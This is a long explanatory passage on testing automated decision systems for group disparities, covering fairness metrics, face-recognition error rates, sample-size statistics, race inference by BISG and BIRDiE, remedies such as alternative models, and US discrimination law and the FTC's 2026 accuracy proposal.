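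The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. According to the equation, this difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, even if the labels had been equally reliable and COMPAS had missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups. The actual ratio was nearer 2, largely because COMPAS also caught a greater share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

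There are two reasons to be cautious about those base rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important error in the datasets ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. A more serious problem is that arrests are only a proxy for crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, policing accounts for some of the difference in base rates, and some high-risk labels count as correct only because of it. Neither problem affects the mathematics, but both weaken the defence that COMPAS merely reflected a real difference in behaviour.

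The same doubt applies to tenant screening. If landlords in group B's neighbourhoods go to court after one late payment and landlords elsewhere wait for three, a tool could be perfectly calibrated to court records and still overestimate group B's risk.

### Which measure should come first

Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* lists seven ways to compare a risk tool's outputs between groups, including several already described. Another is the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which in the tenant example is 1.5 in both groups (480 to 320 in group A and 240 to 160 in group B). A developer who wanted to make the tool look fair could truthfully advertise that ratio, along with the false negative rate, the predictive value of rejections, calibration and the four-fifths rule.

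Supporters of calibration argue that a score has to mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend any one measure, but they call calibration crucial for a risk tool. Without it, a landlord would have a reason to treat applicants with the same score differently depending on their group. But calibration alone is a weak protection. A tool could score people by group alone, giving everyone in group A 10% and everyone in group B 20%, and still be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 15%, it would reject all 1,600 good applicants in group B and none in group A.

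Supporters of equal error rates argue that two applicants who would both pay their rent should have the same chance of getting a flat, whatever group they belong to. *Reprogramming Fairness* argues for this standard, which it calls equalized odds, in criminal sentencing and compares it to affirmative action in university admissions. The usual objection is that if base rates differ, equal error rates may require the company to treat people with the same risk differently. In the tenant example, everyone with a given score gets the same decision, and good applicants in group B do worse because more of them have high scores.

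*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), by researchers from Google and two US universities, shows that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data represent the population accurately but reflect real inequalities. If the data are a biased selection, the comparison may be invalid altogether. This can happen when a landlord tests a system only on past tenants and used to hold applicants from one group to a higher standard. The researchers recommend that testers state how they think the data arose, and also compare people who are similar in relevant respects.

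These objections show that an unequal false positive rate doesn't prove a tool is unfair, but the difference can still do harm. For tenant screening, where a mistake can deprive someone of a home, the false positive rate deserves the most weight, and calibration is a minimum requirement. A large gap gives the company a reason to find out why so many good applicants in group B look risky. They may, for example, have paid rent on time for years to landlords who never reported it.

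For a programme that offers extra medical care, testers should compare false negative rates across groups first. If the ground truth is badly biased, selection rates may be the only trustworthy measure. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and the choice of measure depends on whom each kind of mistake would harm.

A company should publish the other measures alongside the one it puts first. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), which discusses face recognition in particular, found that different measures can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same system and questions the reliability of reporting only one. The four counts for each group take up little space, and readers can calculate most of the measures from them.

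### Combined groups

The Rite Aid order requires comparisons of groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known evidence that these comparisons matter. It tested three commercial products that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's product misclassified about 12% of all the faces, but about 35% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

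Those products have long since changed, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching two faces. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose results contradicted IntelliVision's advertising, tests face matching. In 2019, NIST found that accuracy differed between demographic groups for most of the algorithms it examined. It now publishes ongoing results by region of birth, age and sex.

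Recent figures show how much these characteristics can matter together. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June, gives results for an algorithm that the developer Innovatrics supplied in March 2023. The false match rate is the chance that the software mistakes two different people for the same person. At one fixed threshold it was:

| People compared with others of the same country of birth, sex and age group | False match rate |
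| --- | --- |
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Nigerian women aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 850 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The highest rate is about 220 times the lowest. Age alone accounts for a twelvefold difference among the Nigerian women. A comparison by only sex and country would not show this. These results apply to one algorithm, and others vary widely. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. Grother advises organisations to find out how their own algorithm performs, avoid algorithms with large differences between groups, and raise the threshold to control false positives.

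The causes of the two errors also differ. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height can photograph tall or short people at a bad angle. False positives vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups. A shop that buys better cameras might therefore reduce false negatives but not false positives.

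When software checks a visitor's face against a watchlist, the chance of a false alert is roughly the false match rate between two faces multiplied by the number of listed faces that could be confused with the visitor's. In Grother's example, the watchlist has 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The software falsely matches members of the smaller group with each other at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and members of the larger group at a rate of 1 in 10 million, and it never confuses members of different groups. If 1,000 people from each group walk past the camera, it produces about 200 false alerts for the smaller group and 8 for the larger.

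The two groups' false match rates differ by a factor of 100, but their false alerts differ by a factor of 25 because the list contains fewer people from the smaller group. If staff added more people from that group to the list, innocent visitors from the group would trigger more false alerts, even with the same software. The deployer therefore has to test with a list that has the same mix of people as the real one.

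High accuracy can hide failures in a combined group, as it can in a whole population. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that a medical-imaging model was 89% accurate for men with a high body mass index but detected only about 10% of the positive cases among them. The estimated detection rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, but even 20% would be poor.

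*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) notes that the number of subgroups grows exponentially as testers add characteristics, so no one can test every combination. NIST's five regions, five age groups and two sexes make 50 groups, and recording whether each person has a disability would make 100. If the 10,000 applicants in the tenant example were spread evenly over 100 groups, each group would contain 100 people, including about 12 non-payers, too few to estimate the false negative rate precisely. Testers have to choose combinations where they have some reason to expect a problem, such as earlier test results, complaints or a shortage of similar people in the training data.

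## How many cases are needed, and what if no one recorded group membership?

A test needs about 3,000 cases with no errors to show that an error rate is below 0.1%. Comparing two groups can take a few hundred people in each or many thousands, depending on the size of the gap. Many companies can't make the comparison directly because they don't know their customers' race, and US law generally forbids lenders from asking except for mortgages. A company can estimate race from names and addresses, but errors in those estimates can hide much of a real gap or exaggerate it.

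### The range around an error rate

The error rate in a sample differs from the true rate by luck. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true rate. If testers repeated the same test many times, about 95% of their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate. For a rate *p* measured on *n* people, the usual approximation is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The tenant-screening tool in the earlier example wrongly rejected 240 of the 1,600 good applicants in group B, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 17%. If testers had seen 15 wrong rejections among 100 good applicants, the rate would be the same, but the interval would be 8% to 22%.

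Here *n* is the number of people who could have suffered the error, which is usually smaller than the number tested. Only people the system should not flag count towards a false positive rate, so the 10,000 applicants in the example provide 8,800 cases for measuring false positives and 1,200 for measuring false negatives. When the base rate is low, an even smaller share of the people tested can be used to measure false negatives. The million shoppers in the earlier example provide only 100 such cases.

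The formula doesn't work if testers find no errors, because the interval shrinks to nothing. They can instead use the fact that if the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. The bound is 1% with no errors in 300 cases and 0.1% with none in 3,000. A single error raises the number of cases needed for the 0.1% bound to about 4,700, and two errors raise it to about 6,300. Testers have to choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good gives them more chances to get a good result by luck.

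The cases must also be independent. If 100 volunteers each walk past a camera 30 times, the test has 3,000 passes, but software that confuses a volunteer with someone on the watchlist will probably do so repeatedly. The test is therefore closer to 100 cases than to 3,000 for estimating how many people the software would wrongly flag, so the upper bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%.

### Comparing two groups

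The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Testers commonly aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when the groups are really the same. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of relevant people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

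The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

| Error rates to tell apart | Relevant people needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 6.7% and 15% | about 215 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,150 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Testers need about 270 applicants from group B to find 215 good ones, because 80% of that group would pay their rent. Detecting the same difference in false negative rates would take 215 non-payers from each group. That would require about 2,150 applicants from group A, where about 10% would not pay.

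Extra people from the majority can't make up for a shortage in the minority. Even with unlimited data on group A, testers would need about 145 good applicants from group B to detect the difference between 6.7% and 15%.

With only 50 good applicants in each group, a test would have about a 27% chance of detecting that difference. About three times in four, a company could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though good applicants in group B were more than twice as likely to be turned away. Readers of such a report should ask how large a gap the test could have detected.

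### Significant gaps and gaps that matter

A statistically significant gap may still be trivial. With a million people in each group, the difference between error rates of 5.0% and 5.1% would be significant, although it is only one extra error per thousand people.

A company should therefore set a limit on the gap it will tolerate, along with its other release criteria, and compare that limit with the confidence interval for the gap. In the tenant example, the gap in false positive rates is 8.3 percentage points, with an interval from 6.5 to 10.2. If the limit is 2 points, the tool fails because the whole interval is above the limit. If the interval had included 2, the company would have needed more cases to decide.

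Checking whether two groups' separate confidence intervals overlap is a common but mistaken way to test whether their error rates differ. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 10 of 150 good applicants in one group and 23 of 150 in the other. The separate intervals are about 3% to 11% and 10% to 21%, which overlap. But the interval for the difference between the rates is about 2 to 16 percentage points. It excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant.

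### Many comparisons and small groups

An evaluation that covers several measures and many groups can easily involve 20 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), as with the 20 useless software versions in the earlier example.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each difference has to be significant at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent. But detecting the difference between 6.7% and 15% then takes about 410 good applicants per group instead of 215.

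Holm's method gives the same protection and can detect more real differences. Testers rank the results from strongest to weakest, test the strongest against a threshold of 5% ÷ 20, the next against 5% ÷ 19 and so on, and stop at the first one that fails. With hundreds of subgroups, they may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the differences they report.

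All these corrections make it easier to miss a real gap. People may lose homes or jobs because of a gap missed before launch, whereas a false alarm only requires the company to do some extra testing. It therefore makes sense to test new cases from a group whenever the uncorrected results show a gap for it, and to apply a correction before claiming publicly that a difference is real.

For very small groups, testers can use a pooled estimate, which moves a group's rate towards the overall rate:

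pooled rate = (errors in the group + *k* × overall rate) ÷ (people in the group + *k*)

Testers estimate *k* from how much the groups' true rates appear to vary, and *k* is large when the rates vary little. Suppose *k* is 100, the overall false positive rate is 8.2%, and the tool wrongly rejects 4 of 20 good applicants in a small group. The group's own rate is 20%, but the pooled rate is 10.2%. If the group were larger and the tool wrongly rejected 400 of 2,000 good applicants, the pooled rate would be 19.4%. Pooling prevents a few unlucky cases from producing an alarming figure, but it can also hide real harm to a small group, so testers should publish the original counts too.

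### Asking people for their group

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally prohibit lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) notes that testing for discrimination in non-mortgage loans still requires this information.

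Companies that are free to ask about group membership can run a voluntary survey, but the people who answer may not be typical. Suppose 20% of approved applicants reply but only 10% of rejected ones do. The measured false positive rate in group B would be 8.1% instead of 15%, and the gap between the groups would be 4.7 points instead of 8.3. Asking before the decision avoids this particular bias. The company should also keep the answers away from the staff and software that make the decision.

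Another option is for a trusted third party to hold the group data, link them to the company's decisions and give the company only the rates for each group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, say this may be more reliable than guessing people's race, and cite British government work in favour of it. Someone must still collect the data, and people may be reluctant to provide them.

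Testers can also recruit a panel of volunteers who state their group and consent to the test, choosing enough people from each group, including small ones. The Rite Aid order already requires consent from everyone in a test. Panels suit face matching better than lending, because testers know each volunteer's identity but not whether the volunteer would repay a loan.

### Inferring race from a name and address

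The standard method of inference in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines the racial makeup of people with a given surname and the places where each racial group lives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

The CFPB illustrates the calculation with a person named Smith who lives in California.

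| Group | Share of all Smiths | Share of the group's US adults who live in California | Product | Final probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

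The products add up to 8.06%, and dividing each one by that total gives the final probability for that group. Knowing that Smith lives in California lowers the probability that Smith is Black and raises the probability that Smith is Hispanic, compared with using the surname alone. In practice, testers use a much smaller area than a state, usually a group of city blocks.

The calculation is correct only if surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. This isn't quite true, since relatives often share a name and live near each other. The census list that the CFPB used also omits surnames held by fewer than 100 people, which excludes about 10% of the population.

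A tester can use the probabilities as weights, so that a rejected applicant with a 30% chance of being Black counts as 0.3 of a Black rejection. Or the tester can give each person a single label, for example by counting everyone with a probability of 80% or more as a member of the group. The CFPB compared the two approaches on 190,435 mortgage applications for which it knew the applicants' stated race. Adding up the probabilities overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4%, while the 80% rule underestimated it by 25%. The rule did worse for Black applicants, because only 39% of them had a probability of 80% or more.

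BISG was almost useless for identifying American Indian and Alaska Native applicants. It gave 238 of the 248 a less than 10% probability of belonging to that group. A company that relies on BISG can't test whether its system treats this group fairly.

### How wrong labels distort a gap

Xin and colleagues used a version that also includes first names to assign the most likely racial label to each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race when they registered. Only 65% of Black voters received the label "Black", and 32% received "White".

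Mixing the groups usually makes them look more alike. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive a simple formula for two groups in one area, assuming that names don't affect the outcome among people of the same race there:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the share of people labelled as group A who belong to group B, and *b* is the share of people labelled as group B who belong to group A. Among Black and white voters in North Carolina, about 11% of those labelled white were Black and 23% of those labelled Black were white. At those error rates, the 8.3-point gap in the tenant example would appear to be about 5.5 points.

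A study of small-business loans, *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023), found a similar loss when it compared BISG with race as judged from applicants' LinkedIn photographs, mostly by software. The approval rate for Black applicants was 1.3 percentage points lower than for others when race was assigned by BISG, and 2.3 points lower when it was judged from the photographs. The researchers suggest that lenders who expect a BISG test have a reason to favour applicants whom BISG wrongly labels as Black. Their data are consistent with this but don't prove that lenders did it.

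Labelling errors can also exaggerate a gap, because they depend on where people live. When Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters to typical car insurance premiums for their age, sex and postcode, Black voters' premiums were on average $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. With inferred race, the difference was $3.42. Black people in mainly white areas are often labelled white, so the people labelled Black come disproportionately from heavily Black areas, where premiums may be higher. The study used average premiums for each postcode rather than individual customers' prices, which probably strengthened this effect. Some earlier mortgage studies also found that BISG exaggerated gaps, so a company can't assume that the true gap is larger than the measured one.

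### Newer ways to estimate a gap

Using the probabilities as weights avoids false certainty about individuals but doesn't remove the bias. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses Democratic Party registration among Black and white voters in North Carolina as a test case. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points, but weighting put it at 16.8. The paper's new method, BIRDiE, estimated it at 48.8.

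Suppose 1,000 applicants in one neighbourhood share a surname whose bearers are 90% Black and 10% white, and another 1,000 share a surname whose bearers are 10% Black and 90% white. A tool rejects 14% of the first 1,000 and 6% of the second. Weighting these rejection rates by the racial percentages gives a Black rejection rate of 0.9 × 14% + 0.1 × 6%, or 13.2%, and a white rate of 6.8%, a gap of 6.4 points. This calculation assumes that Black and white people with the same surname are equally likely to be rejected.

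BIRDiE instead treats people of the same race in the same neighbourhood as equally likely to be rejected, whatever their surname. If *b* and *w* are the Black and white rejection rates:

0.9*b* + 0.1*w* = 14%

0.1*b* + 0.9*w* = 6%

The solution is *b* = 15% and *w* = 5%, a gap of 10 points. BIRDiE applies this reasoning to many surnames and places at once.

BIRDiE's assumption is often more plausible, but it fails if the name itself affects the result, as when a tenant-screening tool confuses applicants who share a surname. McCartan and colleagues also note that weighting can be sound for testing an algorithm if the race probabilities take account of all the information the algorithm uses, because the algorithm then can't treat two people with identical inputs differently because of race. This works for approval rates but not necessarily for error rates, since people with identical inputs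 may still differ by race in whether they would have repaid. A company that can't tell which assumption holds should report both estimates.

Chasalow and colleagues developed ℓBISG for smaller groups and other countries that lack name data. It replaces the census table with lists of typical surnames, which a language model can write. Software finds other names that resemble those on each list, sorts them into clusters, and compares where each cluster is common with where each group lives. This comparison corrects misleading lists. For example, "Lee" was on the list of Asian surnames, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. For voters in Florida and North Carolina, ℓBISG gave nearly the same estimates of gaps as ordinary BISG. It also worked for religious groups in Lebanon.

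### Privacy and the rules in 2026

The main objection to collecting group data is that a company could use it to discriminate. Inferring the data raises further objections, because people have not consented to it and usually can't correct a mistake. Someone who deliberately left a question about race blank may reasonably resent a company that guesses the answer. ℓBISG makes these objections more serious because a government or employer could use it to identify members of a religious minority.

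A company can discriminate even without data on group membership, and no one will notice unless someone measures the results. A lender that relies on postcodes, for example, may do this. A test needs only group totals, so a separate team can calculate the probability that each person belongs to a group, report the totals and delete the individual figures. With these precautions, the case for testing is strong, but it doesn't justify storing a guess about race in each customer's file.

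Critics have also questioned whether inferred race is strong enough evidence to punish a company. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million in a case that relied on inferred race, and Republican congressional staff later called the CFPB's approach "junk science". The evidence on labelling errors supports using BISG to decide where to investigate, but not treating its estimate of a gap as exact.

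US regulators now have less use for these estimates. Under a CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB finalizes major Regulation B overhaul* (2026). The rule's main changes don't lift the ban on asking applicants about race, so lenders outside the mortgage market still generally can't collect this data, and they have less legal reason to estimate it. Two civic organisations sued over the rule on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

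Small-business lending was meant to become another exception. A 2010 law directed the CFPB to have lenders record applicants' race, and the agency issued a rule in 2023. In 2026 it narrowed that rule, according to KPMG's *CFPB final rules* (2026). Some state insurance regulators are more open to inferring race. Colorado's draft testing rules and New York's guidance both allow for insurers to infer it when they have no direct data.

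## What can a company change when a test finds a disparity, and is the change lawful?

A company can respond to a disparity by improving its data, correcting what the system predicts, changing the inputs or the threshold, adding human review, using the system for fewer decisions, or not launching it. Fixing a mistake is usually the safest change legally, because everyone still faces the same rule, and it often makes the system more accurate. Giving each racial group its own threshold is the riskiest. Since April 2025 federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law, but people can still sue under it in employment and housing. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat some undisclosed changes to an AI system's outputs as deceptive.

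### What each change costs

The right change depends on what caused the gap. If the system has too little information about one group, the remedy is better data. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for disadvantaged groups, mainly because their credit files contain less information. They estimated that making the scores equally precise would cut the gap in mortgage approval rates by about half. But to get better data, a lender may have to buy new records, or lend to people it knows little about and wait to see who repays.

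If the target is wrong, as in the hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, the developer has to change the target. This is easy if the company already has a better label, but collecting one may take months.

Removing race from the inputs rarely reduces a disparity much, because other inputs carry the same information. Developers can usually do more by looking for an input that measures the wrong thing. For example, a tenant-screening tool that counts all eviction cases penalises tenants who won theirs, so the developer could count only the cases that tenants lost. Removing an informative input can increase errors for everyone, including the group the developer wanted to help.

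The tenant-screening tool from the earlier example gave each applicant a score of 4%, 20% or 50% and rejected everyone who scored 50%. The table shows how differently three changes to the tool would work.

| Version | Good applicants rejected, group A | Good applicants rejected, group B | Non-payers approved | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original tool | 6.7% | 15% | 480 | 88% |
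| Stricter threshold for everyone | 9.3% | 46% | 308 | 83% |
| More lenient rule for group B only | 6.7% | 6.7% | 613 | 88% |
| Rent-payment records added for everyone | 5.4% | 6.6% | 505 | 90% |

The stricter threshold also rejects people who score 20%. Many more of them are in group B than in group A, so the gap grows. The lenient rule approves 266 of the 480 people in group B who score 50%. Half of those approved would pay, so the landlord gains 133 tenants who pay and 133 who fall behind. Applicants with identical scores also get different results because of their group.

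The last row assumes that rent records identify 100 people in group A and 150 in group B who scored 50% but have paid previous landlords on time, and that 90% of them would pay again. The landlord gains 225 tenants who pay and 25 who don't. The gap almost disappears even though the tool applies the same rule to both groups. Real records may be much less informative, and they cost money to obtain.

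Human review can reduce the harm without changing the software. If reviewers reversed 60% of the original tool's wrong rejections, the rates would fall to 2.7% and 6%, and far fewer people would lose a flat. But the landlord would have to pay staff to examine all 1,440 rejections, and the reviewers would also let in some non-payers.

A company can also use the system only where it works well. It might let the software approve applicants but never reject them, or send anyone with less than two years of credit history to a human reviewer. It should base these limits on the quality of the data, since a rule that sent only Black applicants to manual review would itself treat people differently because of race.

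Not launching the system makes sense if no affordable change brings its errors within the release criteria. The company then keeps its existing process, which may have a larger disparity that nobody has measured.

### How to search for a less discriminatory alternative

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose a second tenant-screening model catches as many non-payers in each group as the first and wrongly rejects the same total number of good applicants, 720. The first model wrongly rejected 480 in group A and 240 in group B, while the second wrongly rejects 560 in group A and 160 in group B. Overall accuracy is still 88%, but the false positive rates are now 7.8% for group A and 10% for group B, so the gap has shrunk from 8.3 percentage points to 2.2.

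Developers create such differences all the time without noticing, for instance by choosing how to fill in missing values or when to stop training. If they compare only accuracy, they choose between a fairer model and a less fair one by chance. A deliberate search has six steps:

1. State the business purpose, the measure of performance and the group gap to reduce.
2. Decide how much performance the company would give up.
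3. Train many candidates with different inputs, settings and training data. Some can include a penalty for the gap, so that training reduces it along with the errors.
4. Measure every candidate's performance and gap on the same cases, and discard those that perform too poorly.
5. Test the best remaining candidates on unused cases, since the smallest gap among hundreds is partly luck.
6. Check that the chosen model has not moved the harm to another group or another kind of error, and record why the company rejected the others.

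The penalty in step 3 requires data on group membership during training, but the finished model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input. If the company has inferred race from names and addresses, errors in those labels can lead it to choose the wrong candidate.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a search method for linear models, which add up weighted inputs to produce a score. The method either finds a model with a smaller gap that meets the lender's performance limits or proves that no such linear model exists. Applied to consumer-lending data, it showed that ordinary model-building could leave unnecessary gaps. For more complex models, failing to find an alternative does not prove that none exists. A search also cannot fix a badly chosen target, because every candidate model predicts the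 same thing.

Applicants in group A could also object on principle. The second tenant-screening model wrongly rejects 80 more good applicants in that group, who might ask why they should lose a flat to improve a statistic. The reply is that nobody was entitled to be screened by the first model, whose 240 wrong rejections in group B were no more justified and fell on a group a quarter the size. This reply is convincing when the models are equally accurate, but less so when the alternative makes more mistakes in total.

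### The dispute at Upstart

The longest public argument over this trade-off concerned Upstart, an American company whose lending model used applicants' education and work history as well as their credit records. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared loan offers for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

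Upstart disputed the comparison but agreed later that year to let an independent monitor, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, review its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants substantially less often than white applicants. It identified an alternative model that it thought would narrow the gap while predicting about as well.

The monitor and Upstart disagreed about what "about as well" meant. The monitor proposed treating an alternative model as comparable if its performance fell within the range of statistical uncertainty around the existing model's. Upstart did not accept that this would require a lender to adopt a model that appears less accurate. They had not resolved the disagreement when the monitorship ended in March 2024, and the monitor could not impose its view because the arrangement was voluntary.

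Both positions have some merit. With 10,000 test cases, a measured accuracy of 88% is uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points either way, so a lender that insists on a model with 88.0% accuracy over one with 87.7% may be relying on a difference due to chance. But statistical uncertainty is a poor measure of business need. A small test would make very different models look comparable, while a huge one would rule out an alternative that was only trivially worse. Across a million loans, a true difference of 0.3 points means 3,000 more wrong decisions. A lender would do better to set the acceptable loss in money or defaults before the search, and to compare both models on the same cases, which measures the difference more precisely.

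### Why separate thresholds are riskier than a different model

US discrimination law has two main theories. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact concerns neutral rules, and a claim usually has three stages. The person suing first shows that a practice burdens a protected group more. The company then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate need. Even if it does, the company can lose if a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need.

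A company that reduces one of these legal risks can increase the other. If a landlord sets a lower cut-off score for group B than for group A, it may avoid a disparate-impact claim, but each rejected group A applicant who met group B's cut-off has a simple case of disparate treatment. In 1991, Congress explicitly banned employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lenders may not use race to decide on an application either.

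Choosing among models is safer because the chosen model applies one rule to everyone and doesn't use race. It is also safer to choose before deployment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out a firefighter promotion exam after seeing that white candidates had done better than Black ones. The city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case if it had kept the results. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. A company that compares models before launch is still designing its test, but replacing a model after it has ranked real applicants looks more like what New Haven did.

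*Ricci* was about a written exam, and an opponent could still argue that choosing a model because of its racial results is a racial decision. The current administration is sympathetic to that argument. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's original AI law, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate. A company's legal position is therefore strongest when it can justify the change without mentioning race, for example because the old model used eviction cases that tenants had won.

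### What remains of disparate impact in federal law

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to stop prioritizing disparate-impact enforcement and to review their existing rules and cases. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the effect varies by area of law.

| Area | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Jobs | Disparate impact has been in the text of the Civil Rights Act since 1991, and applicants can sue. |
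| Housing, including mortgages | The Supreme Court recognised the theory under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and tenants and borrowers can sue. |
| Other credit | The consumer finance regulator's rule of July 2026 excludes it. Two civic organisations have sued over the rule. |
| Other consumer services | The FTC stopped pursuing it in August 2026, and individuals can't sue under Section 5. |

The change matters most for car loans, credit cards and personal loans like Upstart's. A lender that finds a gap in these products now faces little federal pressure to look for an alternative, although state law may still require one. Employers and landlords have more reason to keep looking for alternatives. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the same screening tool, and a federal court in California allowed disparate-impact claims against the tool's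 developer to proceed. ACLU (2026), comments from a US civil liberties organisation, cites the case as evidence that automated decisions are not exempt from discrimination law.

### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The FTC published a proposal on 1 July 2026 that could affect what a company does after a failed test. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 had directed the agency to explain when state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs conflict with Section 5. The order set a 90-day deadline (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*), so the proposal was more than three months late. The commissioners approved it 2–0 (FTC, 2026).

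The argument is that AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers believe this, and the FTC cites a figure that over 90% accept AI answers without checking them. If a company steers its system towards a goal that users did not request and would not expect, it has probably misled them about something that matters.

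The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the company considers "historical injustices". Its motive is no defence, even if it only wanted to comply with a state law. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that deception, unlike unfairness, doesn't require the agency to weigh harm against benefits. A change that helped thousands of applicants could therefore still be deceptive if the company hid it from buyers.

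A company can avoid the problem by disclosing its other goals. The disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what users expect, and a sentence in the terms of service is not enough. The further a goal is from users' expectations, the more prominent the disclosure must be.

Hallucinations, false outputs caused by the technology's limits, don't violate Section 5 by themselves, but a company may not misstate how often they occur. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), this position departs from the federal consumer finance regulator's earlier guidance on chatbots. The FTC also exempts cybersecurity measures and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect.

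Testing makes it harder to separate a technical limitation from a choice. Suppose a developer discovers before launch that its tool wrongly rejects twice as many good applicants in one group as in another. It could fix the fault in a month but launches anyway. The errors began as a technical limitation, but they are now also the result of the decision to launch. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, similarly argues that how often a chatbot gives a false answer depends partly on a design choice, namely when its developers make it admit uncertainty.

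The FTC argues that under Colorado's revised AI law, which regulates automated decisions and takes effect in January 2027, developers might alter accurate outputs to avoid liability for discriminatory results. It also contends that Section 5 overrides state laws by implication where they require deception.

The FTC does not appear to have finalized its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The public could comment until 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August. Like the FTC's other policy statements, it would not bind companies even if finalized.

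### The case for the proposal

The best argument for the proposal is that buyers should know what they are buying. A landlord who buys the best available estimate of how likely an applicant is to default could be misled if the developer had quietly lowered some estimates to reduce its own legal risk. She might set deposits too low and lose money, and she couldn't tell why from the scores.

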